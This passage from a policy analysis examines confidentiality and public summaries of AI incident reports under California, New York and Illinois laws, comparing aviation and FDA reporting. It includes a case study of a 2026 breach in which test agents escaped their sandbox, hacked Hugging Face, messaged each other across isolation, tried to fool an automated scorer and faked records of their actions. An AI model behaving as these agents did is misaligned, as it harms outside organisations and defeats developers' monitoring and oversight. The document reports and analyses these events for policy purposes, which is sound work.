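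NASA predicts "a significant loss of safety data" if the protections end. The agency has long experience running the system, but this is a forecast about its own program, and it covers the loss of protection from punishment as well as the loss of confidentiality.

ASRS is also a poor precedent for withholding whole reports. NASA keeps reporters' identities secret, but anyone can read thousands of their detailed accounts of what went wrong. NASA does not verify these accounts, so they can't replace an investigation, but pilots can learn from them without knowing who the reporters are.

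### Compulsory reporting in Europe

A voluntary system can't show what confidentiality would add to a legal duty to report, but Danish air traffic control offers closer evidence. In 2001 Denmark required aviation staff to report incidents and made failure to report punishable. The same reform protected people who reported from penalties and kept their reports confidential. At Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, reports rose from about 15 in the year before the reform to more than 900 in the first year after it, according to Nørbjerg (2003), who worked there.

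An increase of that size is probably not due to chance. But Denmark introduced the duty to report, the immunity and the secrecy together, so we can't tell from the figures how much secrecy contributed. Controllers may have cared mainly about keeping their licences. Some of the new reports probably also concerned minor events that people wouldn't have bothered to report before.

The EU later adopted a similar combination in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, engineers and other aviation staff must report listed kinds of safety event within 72 hours, normally to their employer, which then has 72 hours to inform the authority. Companies must also analyse the events and follow up on safety risks.

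The regulation protects people who report and people mentioned in reports. Authorities and companies may use the information only for aviation safety, not to attribute blame or liability. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report. Member states generally may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations they learned of only through the reporting system, although national criminal law still applies. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or cases where someone severely disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional responsibility.

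An AI law could borrow this structure without exempting the company from anything. If the engineer who put off closing the test environment's internet connection reported it, the law could bar the company from firing them for the report and still leave the company open to a fine.

### Whether companies are like pilots

Critics of the comparison with aviation can point out that aviation reporting mostly protects individuals. According to NASA's statement, reports come from people, not businesses. A pilot who admits a mistake may lose their career, whereas an AI company can pay a $1 million fine from a few hours' revenue and has lawyers to contest it. The same protection may therefore be too generous for an AI company.

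Aviation does have a programme for companies. In 1990 the FAA announced that it would forgo civil penalties for airlines that disclosed their own violations, and it sends them a letter of correction instead (Prentice, 1999, *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*). The company must notify the FAA immediately after detecting the violation, and the case stays closed only if the company satisfactorily completes an agreed fix. The FAA also generally keeps these disclosures from the public. The programme is better evidence than ASRS that regulators think companies need an incentive to disclose violations, but that incentive includes a conditional waiver of penalties as well as confidentiality.

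The comparison is even weaker for incidents in which people die, because ASRS excludes accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates those and publishes its findings with the airline's name. Its investigation of the TWA crash revealed the other airline's near miss. Federal law limits the use of the NTSB's accident reports without making them confidential. The public gets a full explanation, but people can't use the reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so courts have to rely on other evidence.

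The three US state AI laws do nearly the opposite. They mostly require a report only when harm has occurred, so most reportable events would resemble accidents more than near misses. Yet the states keep these reports from the public and don't limit their use in court. Aviation's record supports confidentiality much better for reports of a deceptive model that has hurt nobody than for reports of actual harm.

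### The evidence missing for AI

No study appears to have measured whether confidentiality changes how often AI companies report incidents or how much they disclose. The state laws are too new for such a study, and all three exempt whole reports from public disclosure, so comparing California with New York would reveal little about the effect of confidentiality. Comparing the states with the EU would be misleading because the EU has different definitions, higher fines and longer reports.

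A few companies have disclosed incidents without much legal protection, as OpenAI did after its models broke into Hugging Face. Those cases show that confidentiality isn't always necessary, but nobody can count the companies that stayed silent. A rise in the number of confidential reports would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies had become more candid, that their models had caused more harm, or that they had started looking for incidents more carefully.

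Regulators could collect better evidence. They could record how often they first learn of a reportable incident from a journalist, a victim or an employee, which would give a rough measure of concealment. They could also compare a company's first report with what an investigation later found to judge how frank the company had been. A state could offer a use limitation for near misses for two years and see whether companies reported more of them. It would need to keep its public-records exemption unchanged during that time to avoid the Danish problem of changing both protections at once.

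Even that evidence would be hard to interpret while the purpose of the reports is unsettled. Pustozerova and colleagues note that one purpose could be to help decide who is liable, which would give a company reason to be less candid whether or not the public can read its report.

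## What anonymised public summaries can tell readers

California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so the public's main regular source of information will be a yearly summary. SB 53 requires Cal OES to produce one with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents, starting on January 1, 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. These summaries must combine incidents and hide which companies had them, which is difficult when there are few reporting companies and few incidents.

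### What the summary must leave out

Under SB 53's text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the summary covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since its previous one. Cal OES must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review reports from the public. A single total could therefore mix companies' own admissions with outsiders' allegations. Cal OES must leave out information that would compromise:

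- a frontier developer's trade secrets;
- a frontier developer's cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- US national security.

It must also leave out anything another law prohibits it from releasing. Embarrassment to the company is not a listed reason for leaving information out, though hiding the company's name usually prevents it.

SB 53 doesn't define "anonymized", and it doesn't require Cal OES to disclose how many incidents its summary leaves out. If the summary listed two incidents, readers couldn't tell whether Cal OES had reviewed two or nine. Cal OES could state the total number it reviewed, which would be almost useless to an attacker.

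The law doesn't expressly require Cal OES to publish the summary either. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required the attorney general to publish one, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final law, Cal OES sends the summary to the Legislature and the Governor. The public will probably still see it, because the public-records exemption covers the reports that companies and employees file and doesn't mention the summary.

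California does not appear to have released its first summary, even in draft, by early December 2026. In August, the state's tracking page for the summary, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed, and Cal OES's own list, *Reports to the Legislature*, didn't include one.

The first summary may be very short. It may leave out the year's best-known AI incident, the Hugging Face breach. A Cal OES official said the breach fell below the reporting threshold, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. CalMatters suggested in 2025 that the summary might clarify how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, although readers wouldn't learn which models were involved. The summary may not clarify either point if no company has reported an incident that met the definition.

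### Five companies and four incidents

In a hypothetical example, five frontier developers report to a state, with four incidents among them in a year. The agency sorts the incidents into the law's four categories. To protect the companies, it publishes a category's incident count only if at least three companies contributed to it. Statistical offices use similar rules for business data.

If each incident involves one company and one category, the agency can publish a category only when it has at least three incidents. Two categories would require six, so with four incidents the agency can publish one category at most. Publishing all four categories would require at least twelve incidents, and more if one company had several in the same category.

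| What the companies report | What the agency can publish |
|---|---|
| Three companies each report a loss of control, and a fourth reports a deceptive model | Loss of control: 3 |
| Two companies each report a loss of control, and two others each report a deceptive model | No category |
| One company reports three losses of control, and another reports one | No category |
| Four companies each report an incident in a different category | No category |

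The last three outcomes are much more likely than the first. Suppose each incident is equally likely to fall into any category and to come from any company. The chance that exactly three of the four fall into the same category is about 19%, and in just under half of those cases the three come from different companies. Including the rare cases in which all four fall into the same category, the agency could publish a category only about 10% of the time.

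The agency could drop the rule and publish every figure, but then readers might be able to identify a company from a single press story. Suppose the summary lists one loss of control between July and September, with two people injured, and a local newspaper reported in August that a named developer's AI agent had switched off the ventilation in a laboratory and two technicians had collapsed. Anyone who reads both can identify the company and learn that it told the state it had lost control of its model, which the newspaper may not have known. Journalists have already matched Tesla's partly redacted crash data to news reports in this way.

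Companies sometimes disclose incidents themselves, which can make them identifiable in anonymised summaries. In October 2026, as Hoefer recounts, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. The event probably didn't qualify as a critical safety incident. But if an official summary mentioned a false tip to a city's police, many readers would know whose model had sent it, so leaving out Anthropic's name would protect very little.

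When a published total covers only two companies, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. If the summary reports that incidents in one category injured six people, a company whose incidents injured two can work out that its rival's injured four. The public can't do this without knowing one of the companies' figures. When three companies contribute, each learns only the combined total for the other two, unless two of them share their figures.

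Even a high count of reporting companies can identify them. If the summary showed that five companies had reported incidents, and the state had only five frontier developers, readers would know that each developer had reported at least one.

The agency could merge categories and publish "four incidents at three or more companies", which is safer but gives readers little information. It could also combine several years, although readers might then wait years to see a pattern. Adding the three states' figures together wouldn't help much, because the same developers will probably report the same incidents to all three, and the total might include one injury three times.

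Collecting more reports would protect companies better. SB 53 covers few events that cause no harm, so Cal OES has fewer incidents to combine. The Governor of California refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws in outside systems. If the law covered such incidents, the agency might easily reach twelve in a year, though it would still need three companies in each category.

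Governments could also pool their figures internationally, but few are ready to. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for a World Internet Conference programme and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Medical devices, one report at a time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes far more about medical devices than the states plan to publish about AI. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. The FDA puts individual reports in a searchable database called MAUDE, usually with the manufacturer's name, the product, a code for the problem and a written account. It first removes trade secrets and details that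 could identify patients.

When public reports name the product, a surgeon whose stapler jams during an operation can check whether other hospitals have had the same problem with it. She could not learn this from a yearly count of "device malfunctions" that leaves out product names.

The FDA warns that MAUDE reports may be incomplete, inaccurate or unverified, and that a report doesn't prove the device caused the harm. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from MAUDE alone, because it doesn't record how often doctors use each device. But the FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, so a regulator can name manufacturers and still receive many reports. Nobody knows how many more it would receive if it kept the names secret.

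For about two decades, under a programme called alternative summary reporting, the FDA let some manufacturers report well-known problems in periodic summaries that it kept out of MAUDE, its public database. In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into these hidden files since 2016. In 2016, nearly 10,000 reports of surgical stapler malfunctions went into the hidden files, while only 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions went into MAUDE.

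One surgeon searched MAUDE after a stapler locked up during an operation and found nothing. When he later surveyed other surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. People who relied on MAUDE couldn't learn how common the problem was, which products it affected most or whether it was getting worse. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and that June released the old data, which covered 5.7 million incidents since 1999.

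The secrecy did more harm because the public database looked complete. A surgeon who knew that thousands of reports were missing would not have been reassured by an empty search result. The FDA now lets manufacturers combine some malfunctions into quarterly summaries, but these appear in MAUDE with the number of events they cover. Cal OES's summary could mislead readers as the old system did if it left out incidents without disclosing how many.

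### What the press and company filings already show

Public databases name the companies involved in AI incidents, which the states' summaries won't do. The AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents by October 2025. But the Federation of American Scientists thinks press-based databases like this one and the OECD's monitor probably capture only a small fraction of incidents.

Press reports of AI incidents can increase without AI systems becoming more dangerous. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a count can rise because AI systems cause harm more often per use, because people use them more, or because a larger share of incidents gets reported. The team tested this on driverless cars, since California requires companies testing them to report both collisions and miles driven. The AI Incident Database had only 75 driverless-car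 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and they took an average of 170 days to appear. The team concluded that a statistical model couldn't reliably determine the level of risk from such data.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that experts examine the data and judge which phase a type of harm has reached, such as "rare" or "rapidly expanding". Cal OES could add a judgement like this to its summary, which would help readers more than a total alone. It would need to word the judgement carefully. Four days after the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Readers would probably give an official summary even more weight than a blog post.

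Companies listed on US stock markets must also warn investors about important risks. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these warnings cover the harms that AI systems actually cause. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026.
2. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one of the incidents.
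3. They used AI models to sort both the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human's.

For 1,901 incidents, the team could compare the company's filings from before and after the event.

| When the company's filings mentioned that type of risk | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 44.5% |
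| Only after | 5.2% |
| Only before | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 50.0% |

The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that might cost them money. The share of incidents missing from the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

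Even these results overstate how much the companies disclosed, because a filing counted as covering an incident if it mentioned the same type of risk, however vaguely. In one of the study's examples, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the case counted as covered because filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of that type of harm. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

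The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic was private too, but it filed for a stock market listing in October, so its investors may soon receive similar warnings.

The states' summaries confirm that incidents took place but don't name the companies, and a company's own filings rarely confirm an incident. An investor who read both still couldn't tell whether a particular company had reported one.

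### Publishing more than a count

Agencies could choose something between a yearly count and the full reports. The table shows what the public would learn about the stolen-model case, in which a thief copied a model's weights and a later attack using the copy injured two people:

| Design | What the public would learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly count | Perhaps that one incident happened | Readers can't act on it |
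| Full report after a delay | The company's name, the route and the unread alert | The details may still help attackers, or arrive too late to help anyone else |
| Coded fields without a narrative | That someone stole weights with a contractor's login, and that staff missed an alert | A press story could identify the company |
| Separate versions for separate readers | The date, the injuries and the general cause | A version meant for a few readers could leak |
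| Access for vetted researchers | Whatever patterns the researchers find and publish | The agency might choose only friendly researchers |

The states would also have to collect more, since their short reports need not mention the route or the unread alert.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, already delays the release of some sensitive information. Banks worry that borrowing from its emergency lending facility will make them look weak, so the Fed publishes their names and the amounts they borrowed about two years after each loan. A similar delay for AI incidents would spare a company bad publicity while it dealt with the problem. When the agency published the information, it could withhold any passage that was still dangerous.

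Delaying publication could hurt victims, however. In California, people generally have two years to sue over a personal injury. Someone who didn't know that an AI system had contributed to their injury might learn it from the published report after that period had ended, although courts sometimes let the period start later. Victims should therefore learn of the AI system's role much sooner than the public does.

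**Coded fields** replace the written account with answers to standard questions. Pustozerova and colleagues list details that reports about AI agents might need, including the tools an agent used, its level of autonomy and any access to its memory. An agency could turn some of these into categories and publish them without the agent's instructions or logs.

Dates would be useful too. In the Philadelphia case, the model sent the false tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Publishing those three dates would show the long delay in detection without revealing any technical detail. If many companies took two months to notice such events, regulators could press for better monitoring. The agency could publish the number of weeks between the dates instead of the dates to make it harder to identify a company.

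Codes can record only causes that someone thought of in advance. A form with no code for remote driving, for example, would not have captured the human errors in two of Tesla's robotaxi crashes. An "other" box would at least show that the standard categories didn't fit, and the agency could add a new code if companies kept ticking it. Detailed codes can also reveal which company filed a report, because only one may match a particular combination of answers.

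Separate versions of an incident report would suit its different uses, which Wei and Heim say include preventing repeats, discovering new risks, testing safeguards and estimating risks for insurance. In the stolen-model case, an engineer at another developer would need to know about the backup server, whereas an insurer might need only the cause and the cost. The public version could leave out the thief's route and still report the missed alert.

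If companies write the anonymised public summaries, an official must still check that they aren't too vague to be useful. With only a handful of incidents a year, these checks shouldn't be expensive.

Vetted access lets approved researchers read the confidential reports and publish only their findings. The US Census Bureau runs secure centres where researchers study confidential business data. The researchers swear an oath of secrecy and face criminal penalties for breaking it, and officials check their results before publication. A researcher with similar access to AI incident reports could read every one and find, for example, that staff had repeatedly ignored alerts at weekends, then publish that lesson without naming a company or describing an attack. She could also check whether the official summary was fair, which no other outsider could do.

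In California, if Cal OES showed a report to an outside researcher, it could lose the right to withhold that report from others. Cal OES might avoid this by hiring researchers as contractors, but then it could end up choosing and paying the people who check its work. Legislators could instead authorise access for independent researchers and specify that this doesn't waive the right to withhold the reports from others.

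## What the public learned about the 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally gained internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California officials concluded that the state's reporting law didn't apply, so the state's first summary may leave out the breach. The public already knows a good deal about it, nearly all from the two companies, outside researchers and journalists.

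### Who told whom, and when

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to make the breach public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described a break-in that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with its public models. It didn't yet know whether the intruder had reached customer data or which AI model was behind the attack. It had told law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens, which they could do without knowing who the attacker was.

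OpenAI didn't yet know either. It later said that it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had exposed OpenAI's data. On July 19 an internal alert led OpenAI staff to investigate one of their own tests, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection that day. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

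On July 21, OpenAI (2026) told the public that one of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and that the other was a more capable unreleased model. On July 28, it added that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, Reuters reported the same day that the models had compromised a customer of the New York firm Modal Labs.

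Governments may have learned more in private. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. At an August 10 California Assembly hearing, OpenAI's John Lindsay said the company was also sharing lessons about safe testing with government AI institutes, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

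On August 26 OpenAI published a long technical report that described how the company had responded to warning signs. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios ran the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI accepted that, in hindsight, some of the warnings could have led to an earlier response.

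The July 21 statement had mentioned none of this and had credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. The company may not have connected the earlier events by then, but a reader in July would have thought it had noticed the problem much sooner than it did.

More details emerged after the technical report. On September 25, researchers at Parse published their own reconstruction. According to the AI Incident Database, the agents had created nearly a million shortened links for the attack and had tried to get into Hugging Face's private Slack messages. OpenAI said this was consistent with activity it was already investigating. The New York Times separately reported that two employees had warned top executives about security months before the breach.

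### What the outside reviewers agreed to examine

OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at the company over three visits and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report.

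Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to get the answers to their test.

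The review had agreed limits. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded both the warnings in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The two sides settled on seven questions about the models and their behaviour, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The reviewers did not examine:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective;
- how far the security breach extended;
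- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to prevent another;
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern;
- how training had produced it.

The agreement let the reviewers describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. It also limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the reviewers' private report. The review opens with a statement that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. SB 53 requires developers to explain redactions in their published safety frameworks, but here the explanation came from a private agreement.

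The reviewers took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There was too much material to review without AI, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. In a footnote to the full report, Wijk and colleagues also admit they worried that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. That concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

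Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the review was good but hardly covered OpenAI's organisational failures. OpenAI partly fills that gap in its own report, where it admits to the warnings in May and June. But the reviewers didn't see that report before publication and had agreed not to check its claims, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what it knew and when.

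### Whether the breach was a critical safety incident

Three of SB 53's four categories require harm that did not happen here. Nobody was hurt, and no one has reported damage close to $1 billion. Only the fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer, could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena divided it into three elements and found each uncertain. Evidence published since then affects the first element.

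Arnold and Llerena thought the incident might count as deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, because the models had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But the models may simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The August review found that at least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their actions. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had successfully faked. All the fakes the reviewers found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Since OpenAI ran the test and relied on those records, a regulator could still call this deception against the developer.

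**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The law excludes deception during an evaluation only if the developer designed the test to provoke that deception. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill on set tasks, so Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met. KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

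The hardest element to satisfy is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the law's definition. A regulator could reply that OpenAI itself called the models' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape", and that the definition lists an unsupervised cyberattack among the dangers. However, the law requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk. A few faked log entries are much weaker evidence of that risk than the break-in, so the better reading is probably that the breach fell just short of this requirement.

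The category also applies only to frontier models, and the published accounts don't show whether these models had used enough computing power to qualify. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* quotes the company describing the unreleased model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't establish that either model passed the threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no company had met the law's thresholds when the law passed.

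If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, a California report would have been due by August 4. The outside reviewers arrived on July 29 and did not receive their fullest set of records until mid-August. OpenAI would therefore have had to decide, before the best evidence was available, whether its models had deceived it. Arnold and Llerena object to this feature of the law because the report is supposed to start an investigation, yet a company may need the results of one to know whether it must file.

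### What Cal OES decided

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told the August hearing that the breach had not met SB 53's threshold. CalMatters' transcript contains no explanation of which element of the threshold was missing. Snow acknowledged that the state knew about the breach and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta from voluntary public disclosure. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's portal had received any reports, he did not say yes or no, but replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic.

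Legislators had an incomplete description of the law. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the hearing, summarised the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out the category for deceptive models. Cal OES may have considered that category and rejected it, or it may have stopped once it saw that nobody was hurt. It answered 16 days before the review published the evidence of faked records.

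A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That describes the statute fairly, but hardly anyone has proposed reporting every incident. It is harder to decide whether a company should have to report that its AI broke into another organization's systems with no human directing it. Snow had told legislators that these were the first publicly confirmed cases of their kind. He said Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and had begun briefing developers on their duties.

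### What a state report would have contained

If the breach had met the definition, OpenAI could have complied by submitting a few sentences. The table compares that minimum with what the public could read by the end of August.

| Subject | Minimum state report | Voluntary disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Required | A day-by-day account |
| Why the incident qualifies | Required | No legal classification |
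| What happened | A short, plain statement | A technical report and an outside review |
| Internal use of the model | Required | Described at length |
| The models | Not on the list | One named, the other described |
| The victims | Not on the list | Hugging Face and a Modal customer identified; others unnamed |
| Earlier warnings | Not on the list | Published on August 26 |
| Planned improvements | Not on the list | Steps on containment, monitoring, training and incident response |

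The voluntary account also came sooner, since OpenAI made its first statement two weeks before a state report would have been due. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' disclosures had probably helped the state more than SB 53 reports would have.

SB 53's secrecy clause therefore did not keep this event from the public. The law's narrow definition meant that OpenAI didn't have to file a report, so Cal OES had no mandatory report to withhold. Under a broader definition, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to the state, but the public would have learned nothing from the report unless Cal OES chose to publish it. Herbosch argues that the breach was reportable in Europe, where the rules might have produced a fuller report, but the AI Office would have had to keep much of it confidential.

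One well-documented case doesn't show that voluntary disclosure is enough. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and called in law enforcement, and its investigators had found OpenAI's hostname in their evidence. OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent. A company is under much less pressure to disclose a breach if the victim hasn't noticed it.

Publicity helped uncover some of those quieter cases. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to search about 141,000 of its test logs. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems and published them on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's first statement.

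### Questions that stayed unanswered

In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know. OpenAI's report answered several of their questions, including how the company detected the breach and whether anything similar had happened before. The review described the agents' instructions and found that many agents had tasks they could not complete as intended, which encouraged them to cheat. Other questions remain open.

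| Open question | What kept it open |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI respond properly to the warnings in May and June? | The reviewers' agreement excluded it; OpenAI is reviewing its own processes |
| How did OpenAI train the unreleased model? | The agreement allowed redactions, and OpenAI chose to make them, citing intellectual property |
| Whose service is "Organization 1", where agents stored files for the attack? | OpenAI's choice, as far as is known |
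| What did the security consultants find? | Possibly the law, if legal privilege covers their work |
| Did OpenAI's confidential summaries to Cal OES mention risks from this model? | The law, since the public-records exemption covers internal-use assessments |
| Had any company filed an incident report by August 10? | Cal OES's choice |
| Why did the breach fall below the threshold? | Cal OES's choice |

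OpenAI's report says CrowdStrike, the security firm that helped investigate, was one of the experts retained to assist the company's outside lawyers. Such work is often privileged, so a court might not order its release. Lindsay told legislators that the outside organisations would publish their findings, and METR and Redwood did so.

SB 53's exemption matters most for the internal-use summaries, since they are meant to cover systems like the unreleased model. If a summary in the spring had included a warning about that model, the public would have no right to see the warning. But SB 53 does not expressly stop Cal OES from stating how many incident reports it has received, or from explaining how it applied the definition to a breach that was already public.

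### Victims who heard late

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but other victims depended on being notified. On July 28 OpenAI said it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly, but gave no deadline. Its August report named Modal, which confirmed that the intrusion into a customer's application had not compromised its platform, but did not name Organization 1. OpenAI found no evidence of harm at Organization 1 beyond the use of a single customer's account. That weakens the case for publishing the name, as long as that customer knows, though Organization 1's other customers can't check the finding.

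The delay was much longer in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June and the government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may have discovered the breach only when it searched old records. In the meantime, the portal's operators didn't know to look for an intruder or check whether the weakness was still there. Mission Local describes another late disclosure, in which Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

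Even if SB 53 had covered the incidents, it would not have required a developer to notify these victims. An official at Cal OES could have warned them, but only after receiving a report.

OpenAI later published more, and by October 16 it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI says it discloses cases to share lessons with the rest of the industry. No US incident-reporting law required the list, which gives outsiders far more to study than a yearly count would. But OpenAI decides which cases to include and when to publish them, so readers can't tell whether the 19 are nearly all of them or a small selection.

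### Investigations and proposed changes

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the breach. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 24, according to CyberScoop. Axios reported that others had asked the company to preserve documents. Members of Congress also requested key records but had little success, according to Mission Local.

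Alabama could get more information than Cal OES, because a subpoena can demand internal emails and logs, while a report to Cal OES need only contain a short statement. Investigators often keep what they collect confidential, at least until they bring a case, so the public may not see any of it until there is a lawsuit or settlement.

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their systems better throughout development. It defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise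 that party's confidential information.

Press accounts describe a request mainly about monitoring and mention no proposal for longer reports, notice to victims or publication. If California required a report for any incident that met OpenAI's definition, the Hugging Face breach would qualify, and the word "could" in the definition might bring in some near misses. The definition might still exclude the hijacking of a website that held no confidential information, or an attack by agents on only their own developer's systems, like the one by OpenAI's agents in June.

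Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told him that new monitoring duties would cost smaller competitors more and could protect OpenAI's lead, though Kimura accepted that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. His objection applies to constant monitoring of training runs, which OpenAI says takes substantial engineering work and computing power. It is much weaker against a requirement to write a short report after a model has broken into someone else's network.

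The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and no amendment to SB 53 appears to have followed. Legislators did pass SB 813, which requires the state to certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). These organisations might find dangerous behaviour before a model's release, but testing a model is different from investigating what its developer did after an alert. The lower computing threshold in AB 1, the bill to revise SB 53, would not by itself have made the Hugging Face breach reportable, because it would still have had to fit one of the four categories.
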